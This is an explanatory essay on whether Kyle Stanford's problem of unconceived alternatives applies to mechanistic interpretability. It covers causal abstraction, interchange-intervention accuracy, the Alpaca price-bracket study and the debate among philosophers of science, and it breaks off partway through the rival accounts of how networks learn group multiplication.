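# Unconceived alternatives in mechanistic interpretability: how complete are researchers' hypotheses about neural networks?

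## How a hypothesis about a network's algorithm is stated and tested

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the network performs well, but in most cases they do not know what steps the finished network carries out. Researchers therefore propose an algorithm, a simple step-by-step procedure that might account for what the network computes, and test it by changing the network's internal state to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

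A hypothesis can pass such tests and still be wrong, because nobody thought of a better one. Philosophers of science call this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and originally raised it about theories of nature. How much it applies to neural networks depends on what researchers mean when they say a network runs some algorithm, and on how they test that claim.

### Activations, components and circuits

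A neural network converts its input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, whereas the network's parameters stay fixed after training. The network's components are the parts that produce activations, such as single neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, which in a language model move information between word positions. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the field's working assumption is that the learned parameters implement "neural algorithms" and that different parts of the network learn different steps.

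A circuit is a subset of a network's components that carries out a given behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as lines, and defines a circuit as any part of the graph that contains at least one path from input to output. Many parts that meet this definition are useless, so researchers test a circuit by comparing its answers with those of the full network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the two differ, and an error of zero means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself.

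Researchers can know which components matter without knowing what those components compute. Some researchers find the circuit first and then interpret its parts, a strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". Others start from a candidate algorithm and search the activations for a place where it might be running, which is "what-then-where". Both strategies require people to come up with hypotheses, but in what-then-where they do so at the start and in writing, so it is easier to see what they considered and what they left out.

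### What it means for a network to run an algorithm

Two procedures can give identical answers by different means. One can compute (a + b) × c by adding a and b first, or by adding a × c to b × c. Only the first procedure computes a + b as an intermediate value. The claim that a network adds first is about its internal computation, so the network's answers alone can't show whether the claim is true.

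Philosophers faced the same question when they asked whether brains run algorithms. An early proposal was that a system runs an algorithm if its states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states so that both go through matching sequences. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces this proposal to the 1960s. Critics replied with "triviality arguments" that, if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical system would count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues respond with a stricter, causal condition that a change to the system must have the effect that the matching change to the algorithm would have. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network always give matching results.

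A hypothesis in this framework consists of a candidate algorithm and an alignment map. The algorithm is a set of variables with rules that compute each from the others. The alignment map specifies which internal activations represent each variable and how to translate activation values into values of that variable.

The usual test is the interchange intervention, which Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023) illustrates with an arithmetic example. Suppose the hypothesis is that four particular neurons hold the sum a + b. The experimenter runs the network on (1 + 2) × 3, called the source input, and records those four activations. She then runs it on (2 + 3) × 4, the base input, and overwrites the four neurons with the recorded values partway through. Without this change, the network should answer 20. If the neurons hold the sum, the network now computes 3 × 4 instead of 5 ×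 4 and answers 12. Any other answer counts against the hypothesis.

One swap proves little, so researchers repeat it over many pairs of inputs and report the share that come out as predicted. This is interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a hypothesis with one internal variable, and with every pair counting equally, the definition in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, comes down to

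$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,\tau\big(N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\big)=A_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of base and source pairs $(b,s)$, and $|P|$ is the number of pairs. $N$ is the network, $A$ the candidate algorithm, $X$ the algorithm's internal variable and $Z$ the activations that the alignment map assigns to it. The subscript $Z\leftarrow Z(s)$ means that the experimenter has overwritten $Z$ with the values it takes on the source input, and $X\leftarrow X(s)$ is the same operation on the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms. The bracket equals 1 if both sides agree and 0 if they do not. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. IIA therefore adds to ordinary behavioural testing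 only through pairs whose inputs differ.

When a task has few enough possible inputs, researchers can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues use a task in which the input is four shapes in two pairs, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the right answer is "true" when both pairs match or neither does. Their algorithm has one internal variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second pair. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons represent each variable. If the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. Copying the first variable's value from the source to the base changes the algorithm's answer to "true", because neither pair now matches. Overwriting the corresponding four neurons with their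 values from the source changes the network's answer to "true" as well. The task has 81 possible inputs, which makes 6,561 swaps for each variable and 531,441 that replace both variables from separate sources. Running the researchers' code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, an IIA of 1.

That network was designed for the purpose, and its makers knew where to look for each variable. In a trained network, a concept is usually spread over many neurons, each of which also takes part in other concepts. Researchers deal with this through distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, to learn a rotation of the activations into new coordinates in which a few dimensions may line up with a variable. Gradient descent adjusts only this alignment map to improve the match between the network and the candidate algorithm,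 both of which stay fixed.

### Four candidates for one language model

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method from small purpose-built networks to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt told the model to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise, then gave a price below ten dollars. They kept the two amounts $2.50 to $7.50 apart because Alpaca made errors outside that range. Within it, the model was right 85% of the time.

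They wrote four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. Left Boundary checks whether the price is above the lower amount and leaves the comparison with the upper amount to the final step. Left and Right Boundary makes both comparisons separately and outputs yes if both hold. Mid-point Distance finds the middle of the bracket and checks whether the price is within half the bracket's width of it. Bracket Identity stores the two amounts together as one interval and passes it to the final step.

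These algorithms give the same answer on every prompt but predict different results when a value is moved from one prompt to another. For example, a base prompt with a bracket of $1.30 to $8.55 and a price of $3.50 has the answer yes. The source prompt has a bracket of $4.00 to $9.00 and a price of $1.00. Under Left Boundary, the source contains the value "not above the lower amount", and moving that value into the base should change the answer to no. Under Mid-point Distance, the value to move is the mid-point of the source bracket, $6.50. The base price is $3.00 from that mid-point, which is less than the base bracket's half-width of about $3.63, so the answer should stay yes.

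For each candidate, the researchers trained an alignment at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every position from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and kept the best of three runs. Their baseline was the IIA from a random rotation.

| Candidate algorithm | Internal variable | Highest IIA | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Is the price above the lower amount? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
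| Left and Right Boundary | Is it above the lower amount? Is it below the upper? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | Middle of the bracket | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | The bracket as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the task by checking boundaries. The wide gap in the scores and their further checks support this. An alignment trained on one fixed bracket scored as well on a bracket not used in training (0.95 against 0.94), and scores held at 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". They also ran the search on a model with random parameters, which cannot do the task at all. The search still found alignments with an IIA as high as 0.69, about the score from always giving the most common answer, but these scores fell to zero under the same checks. Because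 a search this flexible can find a pattern where there is no mechanism, the conclusion depends heavily on the robustness checks.

The two high-scoring hypotheses can both be true of Alpaca, at different levels of detail. Left Boundary is the same algorithm as Left and Right Boundary, but with one comparison merged into the last step.

### The candidates tested and the candidates possible

The four algorithms are the tested candidates. They belong to a larger hypothesis space, the set of all candidate algorithms that the investigation could have considered, given its methods and vocabulary. For example, Wu and colleagues did not test an algorithm that subtracts the lower amount from the price, subtracts the price from the upper amount, multiplies the two results, and says yes if the product is not negative. This algorithm also solves the task every time. A language model may be unlikely to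 use it, but the scores in the table don't show whether it does, because IIA is computed for a particular algorithm under a particular alignment map and can't be computed for an algorithm that nobody has written down.

The study searched very thoroughly for where a variable might be located, but much less thoroughly for what the variables might be. Gradient descent adjusts all of the roughly 16.8 million entries in each learned rotation, while the list of algorithms had four entries, which the researchers thought of themselves. They acknowledge that their work is limited by "the space of causal models we think to test". The study's Stanford project page also states that researchers must know the candidate algorithms beforehand, which it calls unrealistic for many real applications.

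Méloux and colleagues state that there is still no systematic method for choosing which candidate algorithms to test. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call proposing candidates "highly ad hoc" and add that it is often unclear how to formulate a plausible one for complex tasks. Even for the toy problem of deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of one to ten, they devised six algorithms by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. Two papers from the summer of 2026, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* and *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, still describe the standard procedure as one in which the researcher supplies a model and then tests it. Both aim to avoid relying on the researcher for the model.

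Networks sometimes use methods that few people would think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock). A person might use simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy built on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

A middling IIA can help researchers find a better hypothesis, as well as rank the ones they already have. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small, an older 12-layer language model, to evaluate the formula "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are simple facts about the input. They began with a deliberately incomplete hypothesis that contained only the final answer, and found a place in layer 7 where it scored 0.78. They then sorted the inputs into groups within which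 swaps worked. In one group "p and q" was nearly always false, so the formula reduces to r, and in the other it was nearly always true. This suggested that "p and q" was a missing variable, and by adding it and repeating the process they recovered the whole formula. But Li and colleagues had built the task from p, q and r and used their truth values to interpret the groups, so they already had the concepts needed to describe the missing variable.

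### Complete explanations and complete hypothesis spaces

"Complete" has two meanings here. An explanation is complete if it accounts for all of the behaviour, and a hypothesis space is complete if it includes the algorithm the network actually runs.

The logic task shows that an explanation can be complete when the hypothesis space is not, and vice versa. The formulas "(p and q) or r" and "(p or r) and (q or r)" give the same answer for every combination of truth values, and, as Li and colleagues note, a network that learns only from inputs and outputs could end up using either. Suppose it uses the second, and an investigator has only ever thought of the first. Her explanation is complete in that it gets every answer right, but her hypothesis space doesn't include the formula the network uses. A colleague has both formulas in his hypothesis space, but the only explanation he has managed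 to support so far is that the network reports r. His hypothesis space is complete, but his explanation is not, because it is wrong for one of the eight combinations, when p and q are true and r is false.

Interchange interventions might well expose her mistake, because her formula also predicts what happens when one moves "p and q" from one input to another. Counting responses to interventions as part of the behaviour makes the standard stricter, but the two kinds of completeness remain distinct, because Méloux and colleagues found incompatible algorithms in very small networks that all reach a perfect IIA.

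An incomplete explanation is also easier to detect than a missing algorithm. In the Alpaca study, all four algorithms always answer correctly but the model is wrong 15% of the time, so none of them fully explains its behavior. The IIA of Left and Right Boundary drops from 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca gets right to 0.71 on those it gets wrong. A missing algorithm has no distinctive sign. Low scores may hint at one, as they did in the logic task, but they can equally come from the model's errors or from a failed search. Wu and colleagues warn that DAS could miss a variable that the network represents in a highly non-linear way. They also write that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction", so high scores don't rule out a missing algorithm either.

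## Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives and the replies to it

The philosopher Kyle Stanford named the problem of unconceived alternatives and gave its best-known defence. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), he argued that the history of science gives reason to doubt even the best present theories, because past evidence repeatedly supported rival theories that nobody had yet thought of. He developed the argument in a book, *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He was arguing against scientific realism, the view that the central claims of the best scientific theories are probably or approximately true. He thinks scientists can keep using these theories without literally believing all of them.

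### Inference by elimination

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its competitors. They find evidence against all but one of the theories that people have proposed, and conclude that the remaining one is true or probably true. Philosophers call this eliminative inference.

Eliminative inference works when the list of options is complete. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If she bought at least one of each, there are four possible combinations. The total alone underdetermines what she bought, because it fits all four. But anyone who then learns that she bought more than six apples can rule out three of the combinations and conclude that she bought eight apples and one orange, because the four are the only possibilities.

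In everyday cases people can also have good, if less secure, grounds for thinking their list is complete. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth must be the killer, provided nobody else got in. The detective could be wrong about that, but she may have good reason to assume it, and Stanford does not object to inferences like hers.

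Scientists can seldom list every possible theory of a natural phenomenon. The French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem made this point in the early twentieth century about a dispute over light. Some physicists thought light was a stream of particles, which implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Others thought it was a wave, which implied the reverse. An experiment by the physicist Foucault indicated that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that even if this refuted the particle theory, it would not prove the wave theory, because light might be something neither side had imagined. John Stuart Mill had already warned that there are probably a thousand other hypotheses that fit the facts but that human minds cannot conceive.

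Stanford argues that eliminative inference is reliable only when scientists can be reasonably sure they have considered "all of the most likely, plausible, or reasonable alternatives" before they rule out all but one. He doubts that scientists can meet this condition when they theorise about things far from ordinary experience, such as the constitution of matter, the minute workings of the body or the remote history of the Earth.

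### The new induction

Stanford supports this doubt with what he calls a "new induction" over the history of science. Magnus breaks the argument into steps, as does Marshall (2021), in *Stanford*, a seminar handout on part of the 2006 book. Their versions combine as follows:

1. Eliminative inference is reliable only if scientists considered all the serious alternatives before they ruled out all but one.
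2. Past scientists typically failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they accepted.
3. Present scientists are probably in the same position, so there are probably serious alternatives to present theories that nobody has thought of.
4. People should therefore not believe present theories insofar as those theories rest on eliminative inference.

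Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, explains that a missed alternative counts in Stanford's argument only if it is a scientifically serious competitor and the evidence available at the time supports it at least as well as it supports the best existing theory. Stanford wants to exclude the bizarre hypotheses that philosophers can always invent to fit the facts. His evidence that an alternative was serious is that a later scientific community came to accept it.

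The new induction resembles the older pessimistic induction, according to which present theories are probably false because most successful past theories were false. Realists often reply that present theories are more precise, cover more ground and make better predictions. As Marshall explains, this reply does not work against Stanford, because his induction is about scientists rather than theories. Stanford claims that present scientists are no better than their predecessors at thinking of every serious explanation, and a theory can improve a great deal without its supporters getting any better at imagining its rivals.

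### Darwin's theory of inheritance and its successors

Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of inheritance. He chose biology because he expected unconceived alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He also chose a fairly recent period, so that the scientists would share basic assumptions with modern biologists. For instance, they had already rejected vitalism, the idea that living things depend on a special life force.

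In 1868 Charles Darwin published his theory of pangenesis. He proposed that every part of the body produces tiny particles, "gemmules", which carry that part's heritable properties. The gemmules collect in the egg or sperm and give the offspring its parents' characteristics. On this theory the parent's features cause the child's features. For example, a child's hands resemble its mother's because her hands produced some of the particles that shaped the child's.

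In 1875 Francis Galton proposed a different explanation, in which parents pass on hereditary material that does not come from the rest of the body. He called this material the "stirp". On his account, it produces the parent's features and, once passed on, the child's. Parent and child resemble each other because their features have a common cause, and the mother's hands contribute nothing to the child's. Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, reports Stanford's observation that Galton's theory closely resembles later, more successful ones.

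Stanford emphasizes that Darwin seems never to have considered a common cause. Stanford finds no sign that Darwin thought of the idea and rejected it, although it could explain equally well what Darwin took to be the central facts of inheritance. When Galton suggested it, Darwin and other scientists found it so puzzling that they gave it no credence.

Galton, in turn, assumed that each unit of hereditary information expresses itself automatically. He did not consider that a unit's effect might depend on its relations to other units, or that the hereditary material might encode organs without itself developing into them. August Weismann, whose "germ plasm" theory came later, did not conceive of a way for specialised cells to keep a full, identical copy of the organism's hereditary information. Stanford's argument depends on these repeated oversights, because a single one would show only that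 Darwin missed something.

Sample objects that Stanford never explains why Darwin missed the idea. The reason might have been a personal bias that his peers did not share, or some local social circumstance. Stanford replies that his argument does not need an explanation, because present scientists work under scientific and cultural limits of their own, whatever those are.

### Problems that philosophers discuss alongside this one

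Duhem is better known for the point that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity and assumptions about what other planets exist. If the prediction fails, she learns that something in the group is wrong but not what. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to discover Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach with Mercury and postulated a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Nobody explained Mercury's orbit satisfactorily until Einstein developed general relativity.

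Philosophers call this holist underdetermination, and it concerns which belief to give up after a failed prediction. Unconceived alternatives are a case of contrastive underdetermination, in which a body of evidence supports more than one theory. They can exist even if every prediction so far has succeeded.

Much of the debate about contrastive underdetermination concerns empirically equivalent theories, which make exactly the same predictions, so no possible evidence could decide between them. Bas van Fraassen's example is Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moves at a constant velocity. Physicists can avoid this problem by making no claim about how fast the universe is moving. Stanford thinks such examples are too few, and too particular to mathematical physics, to cause trouble for science in general.

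Other philosophers have devised recipes that turn any theory into an empirically equivalent rival, for example by adding that the world follows the theory only while somebody is observing it. Stanford replies that these recipes merely repeat Descartes's worry that an all-powerful demon might be deceiving him. That worry applies to every belief, including the belief that there are trees, so it gives no particular reason to distrust scientific theories.

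The rivals that interest Stanford usually make different predictions from the accepted theory, and later evidence may decide between them. Lawrence Sklar called this kind of underdetermination transient. Stanford argues that it is just as serious as empirical equivalence if it is also recurrent, meaning that whenever scientists must decide whether to believe a theory, some well-supported rival probably exists, though not the same one each time. He criticises Sklar for assuming without argument that a vast number of respectable hypotheses await discovery. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, dislikes the word "transient" because scientists may never obtain the evidence that would settle the matter.

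Van Fraassen also raised the objection closest to Stanford's. In inference to the best explanation, a scientist compares the available explanations and concludes that the best one is true. Van Fraassen objected that it may only be the best of a bad lot, since the true explanation may not be among those available. He relied on the possibility of a bad lot and on his conviction that everyone already believes there are unformulated theories as good as the present ones. Stanford does not object to inference to the best explanation as a form of reasoning, but he claims that historical evidence makes it likely that scientists in certain fields have missed serious explanations.

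### The demand for a rival

Michael Devitt criticizes Stanford's argument in "Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?" (2011). Several other critics disagree with one another about where the argument goes wrong.

Many philosophers hold that scientists should keep believing a good theory until someone produces a convincing alternative. Philip Kitcher wrote that if critics "give us a rival explanation," realists will consider whether it is a serious threat. Stanford agrees that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to doubt a theory. But he offers evidence that rivals exist, and someone can have such evidence without being able to name a rival. A publisher who has found errors in every book a certain proofreader has checked should expect errors in the next one, even before she finds any.

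Some philosophers make a related reply about Jean Perrin, whose experiments helped convince physicists that atoms exist. They think that because Perrin worked carefully through the alternatives, anyone who still doubts his conclusion must give a specific reason. Stanford answers, in Marshall's summary, that Perrin may have been unable to think of every plausible alternative, even if nobody can specify one he missed. John Norton and John Earman point to cases where scientists systematically organised the whole space of alternatives before eliminating any. Stanford answers that such a scheme depends on background theories, which may have unconceived alternatives of their own.

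Kitcher's demand is therefore a good reply to philosophers who only imagine that there could be a rival, but it works against Stanford only if his historical evidence is weak.

### Whether the historical evidence is good enough

Magnus doubts that later theories were always serious alternatives before anyone conceived of them. In 1785 the evidence was compatible with both Newton's mechanics and Einstein's special relativity, because their predictions differ negligibly for everything physicists had observed by then. But Magnus argues that relativity would have been a mere sceptical fantasy by the standards of the time, and that physicists would have been right to set it aside. He compares it to the idea that everyone lives in a computer simulation. People would have to accept that idea if they woke up outside the machine, but that doesn't oblige them to take it seriously now.

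Stanford replies that he confined his cases to a few people who worked in a shared context over a short period. Darwin and Galton fit fairly well, since their theories are seven years apart. But between 1785 and Einstein's work, physicists made new observations that were incompatible with Newton's theory. Magnus's objection is therefore much stronger against Stanford's broader list, which runs from Aristotle's mechanics through Newton's to the present, than against the case of heredity.

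In *Presume It Not*, Novick and Scholl re-examine the search for the basis of heredity, up to Oswald Avery's twentieth-century work on the chemical nature of the hereditary substance. They argue that biologists have long known the dangers of inferring that the best explanation is true, and preferred a stricter standard. Under this standard, researchers must show that a proposed cause exists and can produce its effects, on grounds other than how much it would explain. Novick and Scholl defend realism about biology on this basis. If they are right, the failures of Darwin and Galton are weak evidence about theories that meet the stricter standard.

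Stanford's argument also leaves out some of the best evidence against realism. Frost-Arnold (2019), in *Should a historically motivated anti-realist be a Stanfordite?*, points to theories that scientists gave up for a successor somebody had already conceived, and to theories that scientists had not reached by elimination. Neither kind of case involves the failure Stanford describes. Frost-Arnold argues that Stanford can't make room for them without giving up other commitments, such as his view that doubts about realism should be piecemeal. A scientist can conceive of a better theory and still choose the wrong one, so conceiving of every alternative would not remove every reason for doubt.

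### Individual scientists and scientific communities

The historical cases concern three men, Darwin, Galton and Weismann, over about 25 years, when there were far fewer scientists than now. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber, whose objection Ruhmkorff develops, point out that a community may conceive of alternatives that individual members miss. Other scientists soon supplied the ideas that these three lacked. Later communities are larger and have had more time to search, so we cannot assume that they repeat the failures of past individuals.

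Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, does speak of failures by "scientific communities" as well as by scientists. He answers the objection directly by arguing that the space of serious theories seems to have no definite boundary. If so, scientists could search for any finite time and still have little confidence that they had covered it.

Ruhmkorff replies that Stanford hasn't shown this, because individuals may be bad at noticing alternatives even if there aren't many to notice. In the same way, he writes, people's failure to detect tigers reliably doesn't mean that there are probably always tigers.

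He also thinks Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford studied successive theories of the same phenomenon, and by present standards all but one theory in such a series must be false. If scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them, we would also expect most of the replacements to be new ideas. So we would expect the pattern Stanford found whether or not present theories have unconceived rivals. The record also can't contain any clear successes for the realist, because nobody can yet establish that a present theory has no serious rival.

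Past failures might even support present theories. Suppose there are only five serious theories in some field. If scientists have discarded four of them, the fifth is probably true. If there are five hundred, discarding four makes almost no difference to the probability of any that remain. Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford's cases don't show which situation scientists are in.

But this doesn't vindicate realism either. Ruhmkorff accepts that a scientist who fully believes a theory because its rivals failed needs a reason to think no serious rival is missing, and he thinks realists have not given one. Some philosophers try to assign a probability to the unstated hypotheses, and others treat a long, fruitless search for rivals as evidence that there are none.

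### The parts of theories that last

Chakravartty thinks it would be foolish to deny that scientists regularly fail to conceive of theories that their successors adopt, but he rejects the conclusion that realism therefore fails. A theory can be false as a whole but right about some things, and people can believe the parts that are likely to last. Philosophers call this position selective realism.

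One of his examples is the electron. Thomson, Millikan, Rutherford and Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but they all believed that it has a negative charge. Another is Fresnel's theory that light is a wave in a medium called the ether. Physicists later abandoned the ether, but Maxwell's electromagnetic theory kept Fresnel's equations for the intensity of reflected and refracted light.

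Stanford thinks this kind of realism wins only a "Pyrrhic victory", because realists give up so much of a theory that they can no longer trust it as they had hoped. He also objects that realists can identify the lasting parts only in hindsight. As Magnus explains the worry, people now use the same standards to judge which parts of an old theory made it successful and which parts are true, so it is no surprise that the two sets match.

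Chakravartty responds with a criterion that scientists could apply in advance. They should believe in a property if they know its causal role in enough detail to manipulate it in highly systematic ways. Physicists could do this with negative charge. Darwin, Galton and Weismann could do nothing comparable with the particles and materials they proposed, so a careful realist would have put little confidence in their theories from the start. The criterion handles Stanford's own examples well, but Chakravartty admits that he gives only a sketch of it, and people who can manipulate something reliably may not always have identified the right property.

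He also calls Stanford's argument something of a "red herring", because realists already had to say which parts of theories last to answer the pessimistic induction, and Stanford's argument requires nothing new from them. Magnus disagrees because he thinks Stanford explains why theories fail when they do, while the pessimistic induction only records that they fail.

### Davey's condition on inference to the best explanation

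In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey defends inference to the best explanation by putting stricter conditions on its use. He imagines someone who finds a mess in the kitchen he shares with two roommates. He is angry with one of them, so he blames that roommate at once and never thinks of the other. He has picked the best explanation that occurred to him, but he isn't justified in believing it. Davey therefore requires that an explanation be the best of all those easily available, including those a person would find by reflecting calmly or asking an expert.

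Diligence is not always enough, as Davey shows with a search for Bigfoot, the legendary ape-like creature. No one, including the searchers, knows much about the forest or its wildlife. They look by day and by night, in winter and in summer, leave hidden cameras, and find nothing. The best available explanation is that there is no Bigfoot in the forest. But they know so little that they can't tell whether this will still be the best explanation as they learn more. For example, they might discover animals there that flee faster than any they have heard of.

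In Davey's final version, someone may infer that an explanation is true if she is justified in believing that it is the best of those easily available and would remain the best if scientific inquiry continued freely. He includes "freely" so that a dictator can't make a theory more credible by banning research.

Stanford's history bears on whether scientists can know that an explanation would remain the best. Davey gives two reasons for optimism. The first is that many explanations have lasted, including Newton's account of the planets' motions, which physicists can now derive from general relativity as a limiting case. The second is that some tests count against rivals nobody has thought of. Davey borrows an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo about Perrin's work on Brownian motion, the irregular movement of tiny particles in a liquid. Perrin argued that if anything outside the liquid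 caused this movement, the particles would move in a coordinated pattern. He found no such pattern, so he could reject all external causes without listing them.

Davey concedes that evidence strong enough to satisfy his version of inference to the best explanation may also justify the theory directly, which would make the inference redundant. His position is also closer to Stanford's than his title suggests, since both hold that a scientist who has only compared the theories in front of her is not yet entitled to believe the best of them.

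### How far the argument extends

Magnus finds two versions of the argument in Stanford's writing. The first challenges nearly all of the best present theories, and Magnus thinks it overreaches, for the reason he gives in the case of relativity. The second applies only to theories that scientists reached by elimination when they lack good reason to think they considered every serious possibility. On one page of his 2006 book, Stanford warns that his doubts should not extend to every scientific claim and then extends them to "virtually all" theories about remote domains of nature.

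The limited version is much easier to defend. Stanford concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that history can offer only fallible evidence, not proof. In a later talk, *Getting Real* (2009), Stanford used the hypothesis that fossils have organic origins as a test case for when the historical record should cause concern.

Because the argument is an induction, its strength depends on the field's track record. If scientists in a field have repeatedly replaced their theories with ones that nobody there had considered, and the new theories fit the earlier evidence about as well as the old ones, they have reason to expect this to happen again. That reason is much weaker if a theory has lasted while many capable people searched for rivals. Stanford's three cases fall well short of a proper statistical argument, which Ruhmkorff notes would need a way to tell one theory from another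 and would have to account for changes in the number of scientists and how they communicate.

A young field may have hardly any track record, so the new induction gives little reason to think that the field's theories have unconceived rivals. But its researchers also have no history of successful searches to rely on, so they need some other reason to think their list of theories is complete before they can trust the last one left on it.

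## Whether the argument applies to neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability has a short track record, and its most instructive case so far is a small mathematical task. Between February 2023 and October 2024, three teams each published a different account of how the same kind of network solves the task. Two of these accounts had passed a range of tests before another team revised them.

### The group-multiplication task

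A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members into another member. The rule must satisfy a few conditions, for example that every member has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. So do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, because one shuffle followed by another has the same effect as some single shuffle.

The network receives two shuffles, x and y, and must output the single shuffle xy that has the same effect as doing y and then x. Each shuffle is represented by an arbitrary label, so the network has to learn from examples how the labels combine. It scores each of the 120 possible answers and picks the highest-scoring one.

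The networks have one hidden layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, then applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. During training, the networks first memorise their examples and only much later start to answer unseen pairs correctly. Researchers take this change as a sign that the network has found a general method, and they want to know what that method is.

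### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. They drew on representation theory, the branch of mathematics that assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. On a clock, each hour's matrix can be a rotation, and rotating by three hours and then four is the same as rotating by seven. Every finite group has a limited list of irreducible representations, the basic ones that make up the rest. For shuffles of five cards, the "sign" representation assigns each shuffle 1 or −1, and the "standard" representation assigns each a four-by-four matrix.

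Write $\rho(x)$ for the matrix of x. On this account the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$, and scores each possible answer z by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(xy)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big)=\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(xyz^{-1})\big)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and $z^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes z. If z is the right answer, $xyz^{-1}$ is the shuffle that leaves every card in place. That shuffle's matrix has the largest trace, so the right answer gets the highest score.

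Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier statement of this algorithm. They trace the project to a conversation at a party, where two other researchers noticed the connection between representation theory and the task.

Their evidence was substantial. In their main network, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and for nearly all of the variation in the numbers that the network assigns to each input. They recovered the matrices $\rho(xy)$ from the hidden layer almost exactly. When they deleted the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to $\rho(xy)$ in the standard representation, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Deleting what they treated as noise did not raise the loss and often lowered it. They found the same kinds of evidence in networks of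 two designs trained on seven groups.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up for shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. They found that the numbers each neuron adds together before it applies ReLU take only a few distinct values. All the shuffles that share a value form a coset. For example, the 24 shuffles of five cards that move the fifth card to first place are one coset, and the 24 that move it to second place are another.

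One of their neurons tracks whether the combined shuffle moves the fifth card to first place. The shuffle y, which comes first, contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether it puts that card in first, second, third, fourth or fifth place. The shuffle x contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of those places, in the same order, it takes its new first card from. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when y puts the fifth card in the place x takes its first card from. So if the neuron fires, the combined shuffle does not make this move, and the network raises the scores of all the answers that don't make it. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers those. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, and knowing which of these moves a shuffle makes is enough to identify it.

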